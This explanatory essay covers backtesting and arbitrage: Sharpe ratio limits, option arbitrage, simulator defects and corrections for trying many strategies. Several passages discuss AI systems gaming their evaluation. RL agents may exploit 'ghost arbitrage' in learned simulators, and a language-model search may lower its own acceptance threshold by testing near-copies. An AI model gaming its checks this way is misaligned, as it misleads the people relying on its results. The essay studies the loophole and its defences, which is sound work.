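An arbitrage can have a low Sharpe ratio. A free lottery ticket that pays $1,000 with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is an arbitrage, because it costs nothing and can't lose money. Its average payoff is 10 cents and its standard deviation is about $10, so its Sharpe ratio is only 0.01, and a screen for high ratios would miss it.

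### Why no-arbitrage does not cap the Sharpe ratio

Hansen and Jagannathan (1991) derived a limit on Sharpe ratios in *Implications of Security Market Data for Models of Dynamic Economies*. They started from the standard result that, apart from technical conditions, prices are free of arbitrage exactly when some positive random variable m, the stochastic discount factor, can account for all of them. In each outcome, m is today's price of a dollar paid in that outcome, divided by the outcome's probability. It is high in outcomes where investors badly want money.

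If R is the excess return on an investment, then the average of m × R must be zero. Writing that average in terms of means, standard deviations and the correlation between m and R gives

0 = mean(m) × mean(R) + correlation × sd(m) × sd(R)

A correlation can't be below −1, so

mean(R) / sd(R) ≤ sd(m) / mean(m)

The left side is the Sharpe ratio. No-arbitrage requires m to be positive but doesn't limit its standard deviation, so it doesn't limit the Sharpe ratio either.

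A position that costs nothing, gains $1 with a probability of 99.9 percent and otherwise loses $1 has an average gain of $0.998 and a standard deviation of $0.063, for a Sharpe ratio of 15.8. Its price is consistent with no-arbitrage if m is about 0.5 when the position wins and 500 when it loses. Investors would then have to value a dollar about 1,000 times as highly when the position loses as when it wins, which is hard to believe but not contradictory.

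A useful cap therefore needs an assumption about how much m can vary. In the simplest economic model, the right side of the bound is roughly investors' risk aversion times the volatility of consumption growth. With a risk aversion of 10 and a volatility of 2 percent a year, no investment could have an annual Sharpe ratio above 0.2. The American stock market's long-run ratio is about twice that, so even an index fund would exceed this cap.

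Cochrane and Saá-Requejo (2000), in *Beyond Arbitrage*, set the limit by judgement instead. They assume that investors would quickly take up any "good deal", an investment with a Sharpe ratio above a chosen level, and work out the range of prices this leaves possible for an asset that nobody can hedge perfectly. A developer can screen backtests in the same way. If the limit is 1, about twice the stock market's ratio, any result above it needs an explanation. Pav's expectation that true annual ratios rarely go far above 2.5 is a similar but looser judgement. Neither number follows from no-arbitrage, and a strategy above the limit may be real.

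### Three call options

Option prices are a good place to look for true arbitrage because many of them depend on the same asset. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a given date. Suppose calls with strikes of $90, $100 and $110 cost $12, $8 and $3. An agent builds a butterfly by buying the outer two for $15 and selling two of the middle one for $16, which leaves it with $1.

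At expiry the butterfly pays nothing if the share is below $90 or above $110, and up to $10 in between. The agent has received $1 for a position that can't lose money. The middle call must cost no more than the average price of its neighbours, here $7.50, to prevent this.

These are midpoint prices, however. With a half-spread of $0.30 on each of the four contracts, the agent pays $12.30 and $3.30 for the outer calls and receives $7.70 for each of the two middle calls. It now pays a net $0.20 instead of receiving $1.

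| Share price at expiry | Payoff | Profit at midpoint prices | Profit after the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 or less | $0 | $1.00 | −$0.20 |
| $95 | $5 | $6.00 | $4.80 |
| $100 | $10 | $11.00 | $9.80 |
| $105 | $5 | $6.00 | $4.80 |
| $110 or more | $0 | $1.00 | −$0.20 |

The spread removes the sure gain, so the butterfly is no longer an arbitrage. It could still be an excellent bet if the share is likely to finish near $100, but judging that requires a forecast. A backtest that fills orders at the midpoint would record a riskless profit of $1 on each butterfly.

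*DYSANOS* (Buehler, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions that rule out static arbitrage, which is arbitrage visible in a single day's prices. No butterfly may have a negative price. A call with a later expiry must cost at least as much as an earlier one with the same strike, after adjusting for interest and dividends. There are also a few boundary conditions, such as that a call with a strike of zero must cost the same as the share.

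An agent can also profit when prices violate the expiry condition. Suppose a one-month call with a strike of $100 costs $4 and a two-month call with the same strike costs $3.50. The agent sells the first and buys the second, which leaves $0.50. If the one-month call finishes in the money, the agent borrows a share and delivers it for $100. A month later, it can buy the share back for $100 or less, because the two-month call gives it the right to buy at $100.

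A linear program can search all portfolios at once for the cheapest one that never has a negative payoff in a given set of scenarios, with purchases priced at the ask and sales at the bid. If that portfolio has a negative cost, the prices contain an arbitrage, at least across those scenarios.

### Ghost arbitrage

In historical data, a violation of no-arbitrage might be a recording error or a real opportunity. Zhang (2025), in *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, built a three-part artificial market that removes this ambiguity.

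1. A generator produces daily option prices for expiries from one month to two years. It moves each set of prices to the nearest set that satisfies the no-arbitrage conditions, so the true market in this experiment has no static arbitrage.
2. A neural network learns to predict the next day's prices from recent ones. Its training minimises only the prediction error, so its predictions can break the conditions slightly.
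3. A reinforcement-learning agent trains inside the network's simulated market and never trades in the generator's.

Any static arbitrage the agent finds must then come from the network's errors. Zhang calls the resulting profit ghost arbitrage and separates it by pricing each trade twice:

reward = profit at the nearest lawful prices + ghost profit

Zhang makes the correction in total variance, a transformed version of option prices, but this example uses ordinary prices for simplicity. Suppose the network predicts the prices from the butterfly example, $12, $8 and $3. The nearest prices that satisfy the condition are about $12.17, $7.67 and $3.17. The butterfly earns $1 at the predicted prices and nothing at the corrected ones, so the whole $1 is ghost profit.

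The split detects only errors that break the no-arbitrage conditions. If every option's true implied volatility (the volatility at which the standard formula gives its price) is 20 percent and the network predicts 22 percent, the network's prices are wrong but still satisfy the conditions. An agent that buys options before this false rise makes a false profit, which the split counts as lawful.

The transformation also makes Zhang's conditions approximate. Buehler and colleagues explain that the no-arbitrage conditions are essentially linear in call prices. Zhang writes them as linear in total variance, which isn't a linear function of price, so the test may flag some arbitrage-free prices and miss some that allow arbitrage.

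Zhang's main theorem assumes that a simple strategy already earns nearly the highest lawful profit. An agent that earns more than the highest lawful profit in the simulated market must be earning some ghost profit. This follows almost directly from the definition, because total profit is the sum of lawful and ghost profit. The theorem doesn't show whether a particular agent will find ghost profits or how large they will be.

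### The penalty experiments

Zhang then tested whether a penalty could keep the agent from violating the no-arbitrage conditions. The agent's reward became its profit minus a weight times the squared distance between the predicted prices and the nearest prices that meet those conditions. Zhang also trained a version for profit alone, then chose among saved copies of the agent by how closely they met the no-arbitrage conditions. The table shows results under normal market conditions, with profits and violations in thousandths. The Sharpe ratios are per step, not annual.

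| Strategy | Average profit per step | Sharpe ratio | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, no penalty | −2.2 | −0.17 | 7.0 |
| Agent, weight 5 | −20.2 | −1.68 | 6.5 |
| Agent, weight 10 | −17.5 | −1.42 | 3.7 |
| Agent, weight 20 | −20.4 | −1.56 | 4.0 |
| Agent, weight 40 | −9.2 | −1.71 | 4.7 |
| Agent chosen by its violations | −22.3 | −1.60 | 7.9 |
| Never trade | 19.1 | 2.99 | 5.5 |
| Random trades | 9.9 | 0.92 | 5.5 |
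| Follow the volatility trend | 14.6 | 1.96 | 5.3 |

The strategy that never trades makes money because it starts with a position that earns income, so the proper benchmark for trading is 19.1, not zero. The agent without a penalty finished 21.3 below that benchmark, while random trading finished only 9.2 below. When Zhang sharply raised market volatility, the agent without a penalty made a profit of 1.6, but never trading earned 19.3.

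The results don't establish Zhang's conclusion that the agents systematically exploited ghost arbitrage. The theorem is about agents that earn more than the simple strategies, and none of these agents did. An agent that had found arbitrage in the simulated market should at least have beaten random trades there. Poor training would explain the losses just as well.

Zhang's result tables give each strategy's total profit but don't show how much of it is ghost profit. It is also unclear whether the agents earned these profits in the network's market or the generator's. If it was the generator's, the losses could be what remains after ghost profits vanish, but to show that, Zhang would need to report a high profit for the same agent in the network's market.

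The penalties had some effect, since violations at weights of 10, 20 and 40 fell below those of the strategy that never trades. But a second theorem implies that a heavier weight should never increase violations for an agent that has found the best policy, and here they rose from 3.7 to 4.7 as the weight went from 10 to 40. In a separate comparison, a penalised agent had more violations than the unpenalised one. Zhang trained each version only once and describes the results as a case study, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

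Another problem is that the penalty depends on the predicted prices and not on the agent's position. The strategy that never trades incurs a penalty of 5.5 even though it exploits nothing, and an agent that doubles its bet on a mispriced butterfly doubles its ghost profit without increasing its penalty for those prices. Penalizing the ghost profit itself would be closer to what the developer wants.

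Zhang also reports an index of how much each strategy's violations increase when volatility jumps. The agent without a penalty and the strategy that never trades should have the same score under the stated formula, because violations rise by 0.22 thousandths for both. However, the table lists 1.27 for the agent and 0 for the strategy that never trades. The index is therefore poor evidence that the simple strategies are less affected by jumps in volatility.

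So the experiment adds less to the theorem than it first seems to. It does show that penalising violations doesn't guarantee a profitable agent, and that a developer should always include "never trade" among the baselines. A more direct test would value the same trades at the simulator's prices, at the corrected prices and at real quotes. If a strategy earns $100 a day at the simulator's prices, $30 at the corrected prices and $10 at real quotes, then $70 comes from prices that break no-arbitrage and another $20 from prices that satisfy it but were wrong or unobtainable.

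### How large the defects can be

In *AFNO*, Kratsios, Limmer and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about the size of these defects. They trained several neural networks to compute call prices from the parameters of a market model, then used a linear program to look for portfolios that cost less than nothing and never lose money. The next table gives the average profit found, as a percentage of the asset's forward price (the price agreed today for later delivery). Pricing errors are in basis points of implied volatility.

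| Source of the prices | Average pricing error | Share of price sets with violations on the standard grid | Extractable profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that predicts prices | 161 | 100 percent | 26 percent |
| The same, with a penalty for violations | 259 | 99.8 percent | 29 percent |
| Network that predicts implied volatility | 5.6 | 0 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Network that can produce only lawful prices | 14.2 | 0 percent | 0.5 percent |
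| Original mathematical model | – | – | 0.5 percent |

The original model has no true arbitrage, so its 0.5 percent comes from the limits of the search. The program checks a finite number of scenarios, and a portfolio that never loses in those may lose in others. Any result should be compared with 0.5 percent rather than with zero.

The penalty reduced the largest violation from 4.5 to 3.4 but increased both the pricing error and the average extractable profit. A developer who checked only the largest violation would have wrongly concluded that the penalty helped. Kratsios and colleagues tested only one penalty, so a different one might work better.

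The network that predicts implied volatility has the smallest pricing error and appears arbitrage-free on the standard grid of strikes. But Kratsios and colleagues found small, persistent violations at strikes between the grid points. An agent that can trade those strikes could exploit the violations. Developers should check every contract the agent can trade, not just those in the training data.

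Correcting the prices afterwards isn't always possible either. Zhang's correction works because it uses a fixed, finite grid. Kratsios and colleagues prove that a complete price surface, covering every strike and expiry, may have no nearest arbitrage-free surface. For some surfaces that allow arbitrage, there are arbitrage-free surfaces arbitrarily close, but none is the closest. Their preferred network avoids this problem by building the constraints into its architecture.

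Kratsios and colleagues warn that a trading agent may try to exploit these defects and learn strategies that lose money. This is plausible, but the result they cite comes from the linear program, not a trained agent. The program shows that arbitrage profits exist, but it had the whole set of prices and an exact search method, while a learning agent has to find the right combination of contracts by trial and error.

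### Lawful every day, exploitable over time

Even if each day's prices are free of static arbitrage, an agent may be able to profit from how they change from one day to the next. Buehler and colleagues address both problems in DYSANOS, a model that simulates years of daily prices for options on the S&P 500. They fitted it to 891 days of market data from January 2022 to August 2025. Its design guarantees that each simulated day is free of static arbitrage.

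To check trading across days, they look for positive weights on the simulated paths that make every traded asset's expected gain zero at each date, whatever has happened so far. If such weights exist, no trading rule can be an arbitrage on those paths. An arbitrage never loses and sometimes gains, so its average gain would be positive under any positive weights, but these weights make every trading rule's average gain zero.

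A simulation can offer predictable profits even when the average gain over the whole simulation is zero. Suppose an asset rises 1 percent after every up day and falls 1 percent after every down day, and both kinds of day are equally common. Its average return is zero, but an agent that looks at the previous day can profit every time. Buehler and colleagues therefore developed a test of whether expected returns are zero given the information available at the time.

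After reweighting 100,000 paths, they found no dynamic arbitrage, to numerical accuracy, in a set of 48 options and the index. The result doesn't cover the other options the model can price. They also call their reweighting method brittle and unsuitable for production, because it took repeated attempts to find weights that worked.

A simulator can pass this test and still have unrealistic expected returns. Before reweighting, the assets can have large expected gains, and an agent trained on the original paths will pursue them. Those gains might be fair compensation for risk or an error in the model, and checking for no-arbitrage doesn't show which.

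### Profits from the agent's own trades

A simulator that models market impact can contain another loophole. Suppose an order for n shares moves the price permanently by √n cents, and each share fills n/2 cents worse than the price before the order. An agent buys four shares one at a time, starting from a price of $100.00. It pays $400.08, and the price rises to $100.04. It then sells the shares in two orders of two for about $400.092, making a profit of about 1.2 cents.

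The first sale fills at $100.03 a share and lowers the price by only 1.4 cents, because the square root of two is less than two. The second fills at about $100.016. The agent receives $400.092 and ends with no shares and a profit of 1.2 cents, without any information about the shares' value. If permanent impact were proportional to order size, the first sale would have lowered the price by 2 cents and the profit would have been zero.

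Huberman and Stanzl (2004) showed in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* that if permanent price impact follows the same rule at all times, it must be proportional to the amount traded. Otherwise, some sequence of trades will earn unlimited expected profits with an unlimited Sharpe ratio. The square-root rule for trading costs describes a whole order. A developer who applies it to each small trade as a permanent price change accidentally makes such profits possible.

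In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested whether an agent can find such strategies by itself. They use the term dynamic arbitrage for a series of trades that starts and ends with no holdings and has a positive expected profit only because the trades move prices. Unlike a true arbitrage, it can lose money on any one attempt.

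One study compared a reinforcement-learning agent with a method that was given the correct market equations but had to estimate the strength of the price impact from the same amount of simulated data. At intermediate volatility, the agent outperformed the other method and found profitable manipulation even with little training data. At low volatility, the other method did better because it could estimate the impact accurately. At high volatility, neither could find profitable manipulation.

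A developer can't assume that a loophole is harmless because noisy prices hide it. But the profits from exploiting it exist only in a market that responds to trades by a fixed formula. Real traders may notice a pattern and stop reacting to it, and deliberate manipulation can be illegal.

One way to test an impact model is to train an agent in a version of the simulator where prices are random apart from the agent's own effect on them. The agent must begin and end each episode with no holdings. If its average profit is too large to be due to chance, the profit must come from the impact model.

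### Violations that are real

Some real markets do break no-arbitrage. On a prediction market, a "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens, and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If "yes" costs 48 cents and "no" costs 49 cents, buying both guarantees $1 for 97 cents. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, a 2025 study by Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, found many such cases on the platform Polymarket and estimated that traders had made about $40 million from them.

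Even these profits carry risk, because if only one of the two orders fills, the trader is left with an ordinary bet. The money may also be tied up until the event is decided. A gain of 3 cents on 97 cents over six months is about 6 percent a year, which has to be compared with the interest on cash.

In other cases, traders can see a violation but can't act on it. In March 2000, the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least one and a half times as much as a Palm share. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, report that Palm closed its first day at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81. To profit from the mispricing, a trader had to short Palm, but Palm shares were scarce and expensive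 to borrow. A backtest that assumed free, unlimited borrowing would have recorded a large profit.

Many violations in option data are smaller than the spread, like the butterfly above. *Detecting and repairing arbitrage in traded option prices* (Cohen, Reisinger and Wang, 2020) uses a linear program to find the smallest price changes that remove the arbitrage, taking the bid and ask into account. If the program can do this without moving any price outside its spread, nobody could have made a sure profit by trading at the quotes. If it can't, the developer should check that the quotes were live at the same moment and how many contracts they covered, since a stale quote can produce the same result.

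Deleting every violation from historical data would therefore remove some real opportunities along with the errors. Deletion is much easier to justify when the prices come from a learned model whose training data had no violations.

A trader can also know that mispricing exists without knowing where it is, a problem that *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage* (Da, Nagel and Xiu, 2024) analyses. Suppose 1,000 stocks each have an expected return 1 percentage point a year too high or too low, and independent volatility of 30 percent after hedging their common movement. A trader who knew the direction of each stock's mispricing could earn an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.05.

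An agent with ten years of data has to estimate those directions, and each estimate has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, far larger than the 1 point it is looking for. If it sizes its positions in proportion to the estimates, its portfolio has an expected Sharpe ratio of only about 0.11 on new data, but would show a ratio of about 10 on the ten years used to make the estimates.

Da, Nagel and Xiu conclude that such mispricing can survive because traders can't learn enough about it to remove it. Using more than 50 years of monthly returns on American stocks, they found that every strategy they considered had a fairly low Sharpe ratio on new data, although a trader with perfect knowledge would have achieved a considerably higher one.

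## Correcting for the number of strategies tried

Even a backtest with obtainable prices, realistic costs and no arbitrage can show a high Sharpe ratio by luck, and this becomes more likely with every strategy the developer tries. Developers usually test many combinations of signals, holding periods and risk limits, then report the best result. A language model can write and test a hundred strategies in about an hour.

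### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Suppose a developer tests 100 independent strategies on five years of data, and none of them has any skill. Each true Sharpe ratio is zero, but each measured annual ratio has a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.45. There is a 90 percent chance that at least one strategy has a t-statistic above 2. On average, the best of the 100 has a measured annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.1.

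Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for this maximum. Measured in standard errors, the best of N worthless strategies averages

K(N) ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), and e is about 2.718. With 100 strategies, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the level that one strategy in 100 exceeds on average. The best result averages slightly more than 2.33 because it is sometimes far above that level but seldom far below it. The term containing e, here 2.68, adjusts for this. The formula gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or 2.53 standard errors, which is about 1.13 with a standard error of about 0.45.

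| Independent strategies tried | Expected best annual ratio, 1 year of data | Expected best annual ratio, 5 years of data | Years of data at which the expected best is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

Bailey and colleagues call the figure in the last column the minimum backtest length. It equals (K(N) / target ratio)², with a target of 1 here. At that length, luck alone still produces a ratio of 1 on average, so a backtest that meets the minimum can still mislead.

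Most of the inflation in the best Sharpe ratio comes from the first few dozen trials. Going from 1 strategy to 100 raises the expected best ratio on five years of data from 0 to 1.13, while going from 100 to 10,000 adds only 0.6. A developer who tried "just a few versions" therefore needs the correction almost as much as one who ran a huge search.

### The Probabilistic and Deflated Sharpe Ratios

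The Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio compares one record with a chosen benchmark:

PSR(S*) = Φ( (S − S*) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × S + ((kurt − 1) / 4) × S²) )

- S is the observed Sharpe ratio per period. For daily returns, this is the annual ratio divided by √252.
- S* is the benchmark ratio in the same units, often zero.
- T is the number of returns.
- skew is the skewness of the returns, which is negative if large losses are more common than large gains.
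- kurt is their kurtosis (3 for a normal distribution).
- Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard errors into a probability.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, extended this to strategies that a developer selects from many. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio uses the same formula but replaces the benchmark with the best ratio expected from luck:

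S* = √V × K(N)

V is the variance of the per-period Sharpe ratios across all N trials. Its square root measures their spread, and a wider spread raises the highest Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone.

For example, a strategy might have an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of normally distributed daily returns. If the trials' annual Sharpe ratios varied only because of noise, their standard deviation would be 0.45.

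| Trials behind the result | Luck threshold, annual | Deflated Sharpe Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | above 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

The usual requirement is 0.95, so the same record passes if it was the best of 10 trials but fails if it was the best of 100. With 100 trials, the strategy would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.87 to pass.

A Deflated Sharpe Ratio of 0.79 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would produce a worse record than this one 79 percent of the time. People often misread it as a 79 percent chance that the strategy beats luck. That chance also depends on how rare real strategies are among those the developer tries, which the formula leaves out.

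### The probability of backtest overfitting

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) use ranks instead. They repeatedly pick the strategy that performs best on one half of the data and check where it ranks on the other half.

1. Put the returns of all N strategies in a table, with one row per day and one column per strategy. Include the discarded strategies.
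2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks. With 16 blocks, five years of data gives blocks of just under four months.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. For 16 blocks there are 12,870.
4. For each choice, find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on the chosen blocks. Then rank that strategy among all N on the remaining blocks, counting the worst as 1.
5. Divide the rank by N + 1 to get a relative rank ω, and compute λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)). This is zero at the median and negative below it.
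6. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices for which λ is zero or negative.

Suppose there are nine strategies and four blocks. There are six ways to choose two of the blocks, so there are six winners. If they rank 8, 3, 6, 2, 4 and 5 on the remaining blocks, where 9 is best, four of them are at or below the median rank of 5, and the estimate is 4/6, or 0.67.

If the strategies are independent and none has skill, the winner on one half of the data is equally likely to rank anywhere on the other, so the estimate averages about 0.5. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if the estimate exceeds 0.05. In one of their examples, it was 0.74. The winners in that example had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 on the half used to select them, and 78 percent lost money on the other half.

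The method needs no assumption about the distribution of returns and uses each half for both selection and testing. But each half mixes early and late blocks, so a pattern that worked throughout the design window and stopped working afterwards will get a good score.

### A language model's best of 100

Gencay applied both measures to strategies written by language models. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 100 complete strategies for large American stocks. Its prompts rotated through a list of ideas such as momentum, reversal and low volatility. The system tested each strategy on the design window, 2017 to 2021, and recorded every result automatically. Ninety-nine were valid, and the reference strategies brought the count to 102 trials.

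The best candidate was a contrarian strategy that ranked stocks each month by recent returns and unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio in the design window was 1.69, well above the 1.15 from holding all the stocks in equal weights. It exceeded the luck threshold for 102 trials, which was 1.21, by 0.48. Over five years, that margin is about 1.07 standard errors, which gives a Deflated Sharpe Ratio of 0.86, short of the required 0.95.

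In the evaluation window, 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It earned 4.7 percent over the four years, while holding all the stocks earned 40.8 percent.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, design window | Deflated Sharpe Ratio | Probability of overfitting | Sharpe ratio, evaluation window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, best of about 100 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, best of about 80 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
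| GPT-4.1, five searches of 18 trials | – | 0.15 to 0.29 | – | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| Equal holdings of all stocks | 1.15 | 0.99 | – | 0.60 |
| S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | 0.67 |

The two passive benchmarks passed. Nobody searched for them, so each counts as a single trial with a threshold of zero. When Gencay counted equal holdings as one of the 102 trials, its Deflated Sharpe Ratio dropped to 0.45, though its returns had not changed. In a smaller experiment with nine trials, equal holdings scored 0.97, while the S&P 500 fund, which millions of people hold, narrowly failed with 0.94.

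Passing shows that these benchmarks probably had a positive expected return in the design window. It doesn't show skill, because they earned the stock market's risk premium. Their passing still matters, because a test that rejects everything would be useless.

Gencay also ran a longer experiment on 39 exchange-traded funds that hold stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies. A strategy passed if the 95 percent interval for its Sharpe ratio over the nine-year evaluation window excluded zero. The S&P 500 fund passed with a ratio of 0.85, and equal holdings of all 39 funds passed with 0.71. The strategy the language model found had a ratio of 0.37 in the design window and −0.23 in the evaluation window. A portfolio with random positions made 23 percent over the nine years, so a profit on later data does not prove skill.

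### Why the two measures disagreed

The best GPT-4.1 strategy had a probability of overfitting of only 0.01, which normally indicates a sound selection. Gencay attributes this to most of the other candidates losing money, which kept the winner near the top of the group even when its own profit was small.

Suppose 99 strategies trade so often that costs lose them 10 percent a year, and one strategy hardly trades and earns nothing. That strategy ranks first on every half of the data, whether the half is used for selection or testing, so its probability of overfitting is zero. Its Sharpe ratio is also zero, so it would fail a test based on the Deflated Sharpe Ratio, which depends on the size of the return and not on the rank. Bailey and colleagues warn that a strategy can have a probability of overfitting near zero and still be likely to lose money for reasons other than overfitting.

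In the experiment on 39 funds, the probability of overfitting was 0.80, and the discovery later lost money. The two measures therefore detect different failures, and a developer should compute both.

Adding more tests may not help much. *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, by a company that sells backtesting software, combines the two measures with three others in a single score. In simulated markets, the combined score ranked a strategy with a real edge above a worthless one 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 98.8 percent for the Deflated Sharpe Ratio alone. On real market data not used to design it, the combined score had no significant relationship with later results, but few of the strategies in that sample seem to have had any edge to detect.

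### Putting the threshold inside the search

Developers normally apply these corrections after the search. In a follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) recalculated the luck threshold after every trial and let the system accept a strategy only if it beat the current threshold. This creates a loophole, because the system can change the threshold through the strategies it chooses to test.

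The threshold is √V × K(N), and adding a trial whose result exactly equals the average lowers it. The trial adds nothing to the total squared deviation but raises the number of trials by one, so the spread √V shrinks by a fraction of about 1/(2N). K(N) grows by a smaller fraction, about 1/(2N × ln N). At 100 trials, one more average result lowers the spread by 0.5 percent and raises K(N) by about 0.1 percent.

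Testing near-copies of an average strategy can lower the threshold enough for a failing strategy to pass. Suppose the annualized Sharpe ratios of 30 trials have a spread of 0.50. K(30) is 2.07, so the threshold is 1.04, and a strategy with a ratio of 0.9 fails. The system then tests 30 near-copies of an average strategy. The spread drops to 0.35, K(60) is 2.35, and the threshold falls to 0.82. The strategy with a ratio of 0.9 now passes, although the evidence for it hasn't changed.

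Gençay proposes two defences. One is a floor on the variance, fixed in advance from earlier searches, which limits how far copies can lower the threshold. The other is a threshold that can rise but never fall. The system also rejects exact duplicates before testing them. To test the defences, Gençay inserted 30 average near-copies into 12 recorded searches. The threshold fell by a median of 0.18 without either defence and by 0.05 with the variance floor. The threshold that could only rise did not fall.

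A rising threshold still gives the system a reason to stop exploring, though this is a smaller problem. Once the system has an acceptable strategy, testing an unusual one may permanently raise the threshold and disqualify the strategy it already has, a risk it avoids by testing another near-copy.

It is unclear whether language models exploit the loophole on their own. When GPT-4.1 could see an unprotected threshold, 69 percent of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65 percent when it saw only the ordinary results and 64 percent with a threshold that could not fall. Each figure is the median of three searches, and the difference almost disappears under other definitions of a near-copy.

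Gençay ran 53 searches with two language models, most of them with 100 candidates. All 16 searches without a threshold reported a strategy. Of the 37 searches with a threshold, 36 certified no strategy. The one certified strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 in the evaluation window, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. Across all 53 searches, no selected strategy had an interval that excluded zero.

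Stopping the system once the threshold had stayed at or above the best result for three trials in a row also cut the cost from $1.80 to about $0.10, because the system finished after 8 or 9 trials. But Gençay never planted a genuine strategy among the candidates, so nobody knows how often the threshold or the early stopping would have missed one.

### Near-copies and the effective number of trials

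K(N) assumes independent trials, but a language model that revises its own ideas produces many similar strategies. Gençay estimated how many independent return series would carry the same variety as each search. For searches of about 100 trials, a method based on the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix gave 6 to 8. A simpler formula, known as the Kish size, gave 10 to 32:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × average correlation)

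An average correlation of only 0.05 reduces 100 trials to about 17.

A developer who uses the full count will therefore set the threshold too high. Gençay found that an effective count would have lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36. The live system still uses the full count because, with an effective count, many near-copies would reduce both N and V and make the loophole larger. An effective count is safer after the search is over, which is when *Equity Strategy Backtesting* uses one.

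How the trials are counted can decide whether a strategy passes. If the 102 trials behind the strategy with a ratio of 1.69 had counted as 20, with the same spread, the threshold would have been about 0.91 instead of 1.21. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio would have been 0.96, and the strategy would have passed, yet it went on to earn almost nothing. One case can't settle which count is better, but a developer should report both and be cautious about a strategy that passes with only one.

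### Checking the results every day

So far the developer has looked at the results once, after a fixed number of years. In practice, people watch a strategy's record as it grows and stop when it looks convincing. An ordinary significance test gives a worthless strategy a 5 percent chance of passing if the developer checks once. If the developer checks every day for years, the chance that it passes at some point is far higher.

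Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, built a test called PROMOTE that stays valid however often anyone looks. It works like a series of bets that the strategy makes money. Each strategy begins with a stake of 1, and after every period the system multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × Y

Y is the strategy's return after costs, scaled and limited to between −1 and 1, and λ is a bet size chosen before the return is known. If λ is 0.1 and the Y values are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, a stake of 1 becomes 1.05 × 0.98 × 1.04, or about 1.07. The full version averages the stakes from five fixed bet sizes.

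If the strategy's expected score is never above zero, the expected stake can't grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that a stake starting at 1 ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. To cover many strategies, the developer divides a total budget of 1 among them. The stake of a strategy with share π must reach 1 / (0.05 × π), which is 480 for 24 equal shares. New strategies can join at any time, but each takes some of the remaining budget and starts with a stake of 1, using only returns from after it joined. Changing a parameter creates a new strategy that needs its own share.

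Benhamou and colleagues tested this on 24 calendar rules, such as changing stock holdings at the turn of the month. They simulated 3,000 histories in which no rule had an edge. When they applied an ordinary test daily, at least one rule passed in 94.5 percent of the histories. No rule passed PROMOTE in any of them. In a separate simulation, an agent picked new strategies based on their past results. At least one strategy wrongly passed the ordinary test in 93 percent of those runs, and PROMOTE in 1.8 percent.

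They then gave one rule an artificial edge and measured how often PROMOTE found it within the 11.4 years of data.

| Added return per year, before costs | Share of histories in which the rule passed | Median time to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 percent | 0 percent | – |
| 9.6 percent | 8 percent | 10.2 years |
| 14.4 percent | 70 percent | 9.2 years |
| 19.2 percent | 99 percent | 6.9 years |
| 28.8 percent | 100 percent | 4.2 years |

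This test would usually miss an extra return of 9.6 percent a year, which many investors would be delighted to have. On the real data from 2015 to 2026, none of the 24 rules passed. The highest stake was 1.93, far below the 480 needed to pass. One rule passed the ordinary test in January 2016, but it lost 0.9 percent a year over the full period.

A strategy can pass even after its edge has disappeared, because the stake keeps what it won in good years. Limiting each score to between −1 and 1 can also hide the size of a rare, very large loss. Benhamou and colleagues therefore propose approvals that expire, with a new share of the budget for each renewal.

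### An honest count

All of these methods fail if the developer leaves out trials. If someone tries 1,000 strategies on five years of data but reports only 10, the luck threshold will be 0.70 instead of 1.46, and a worthless strategy will probably pass. Bailey and colleagues say that published backtests almost never include the number of trials.

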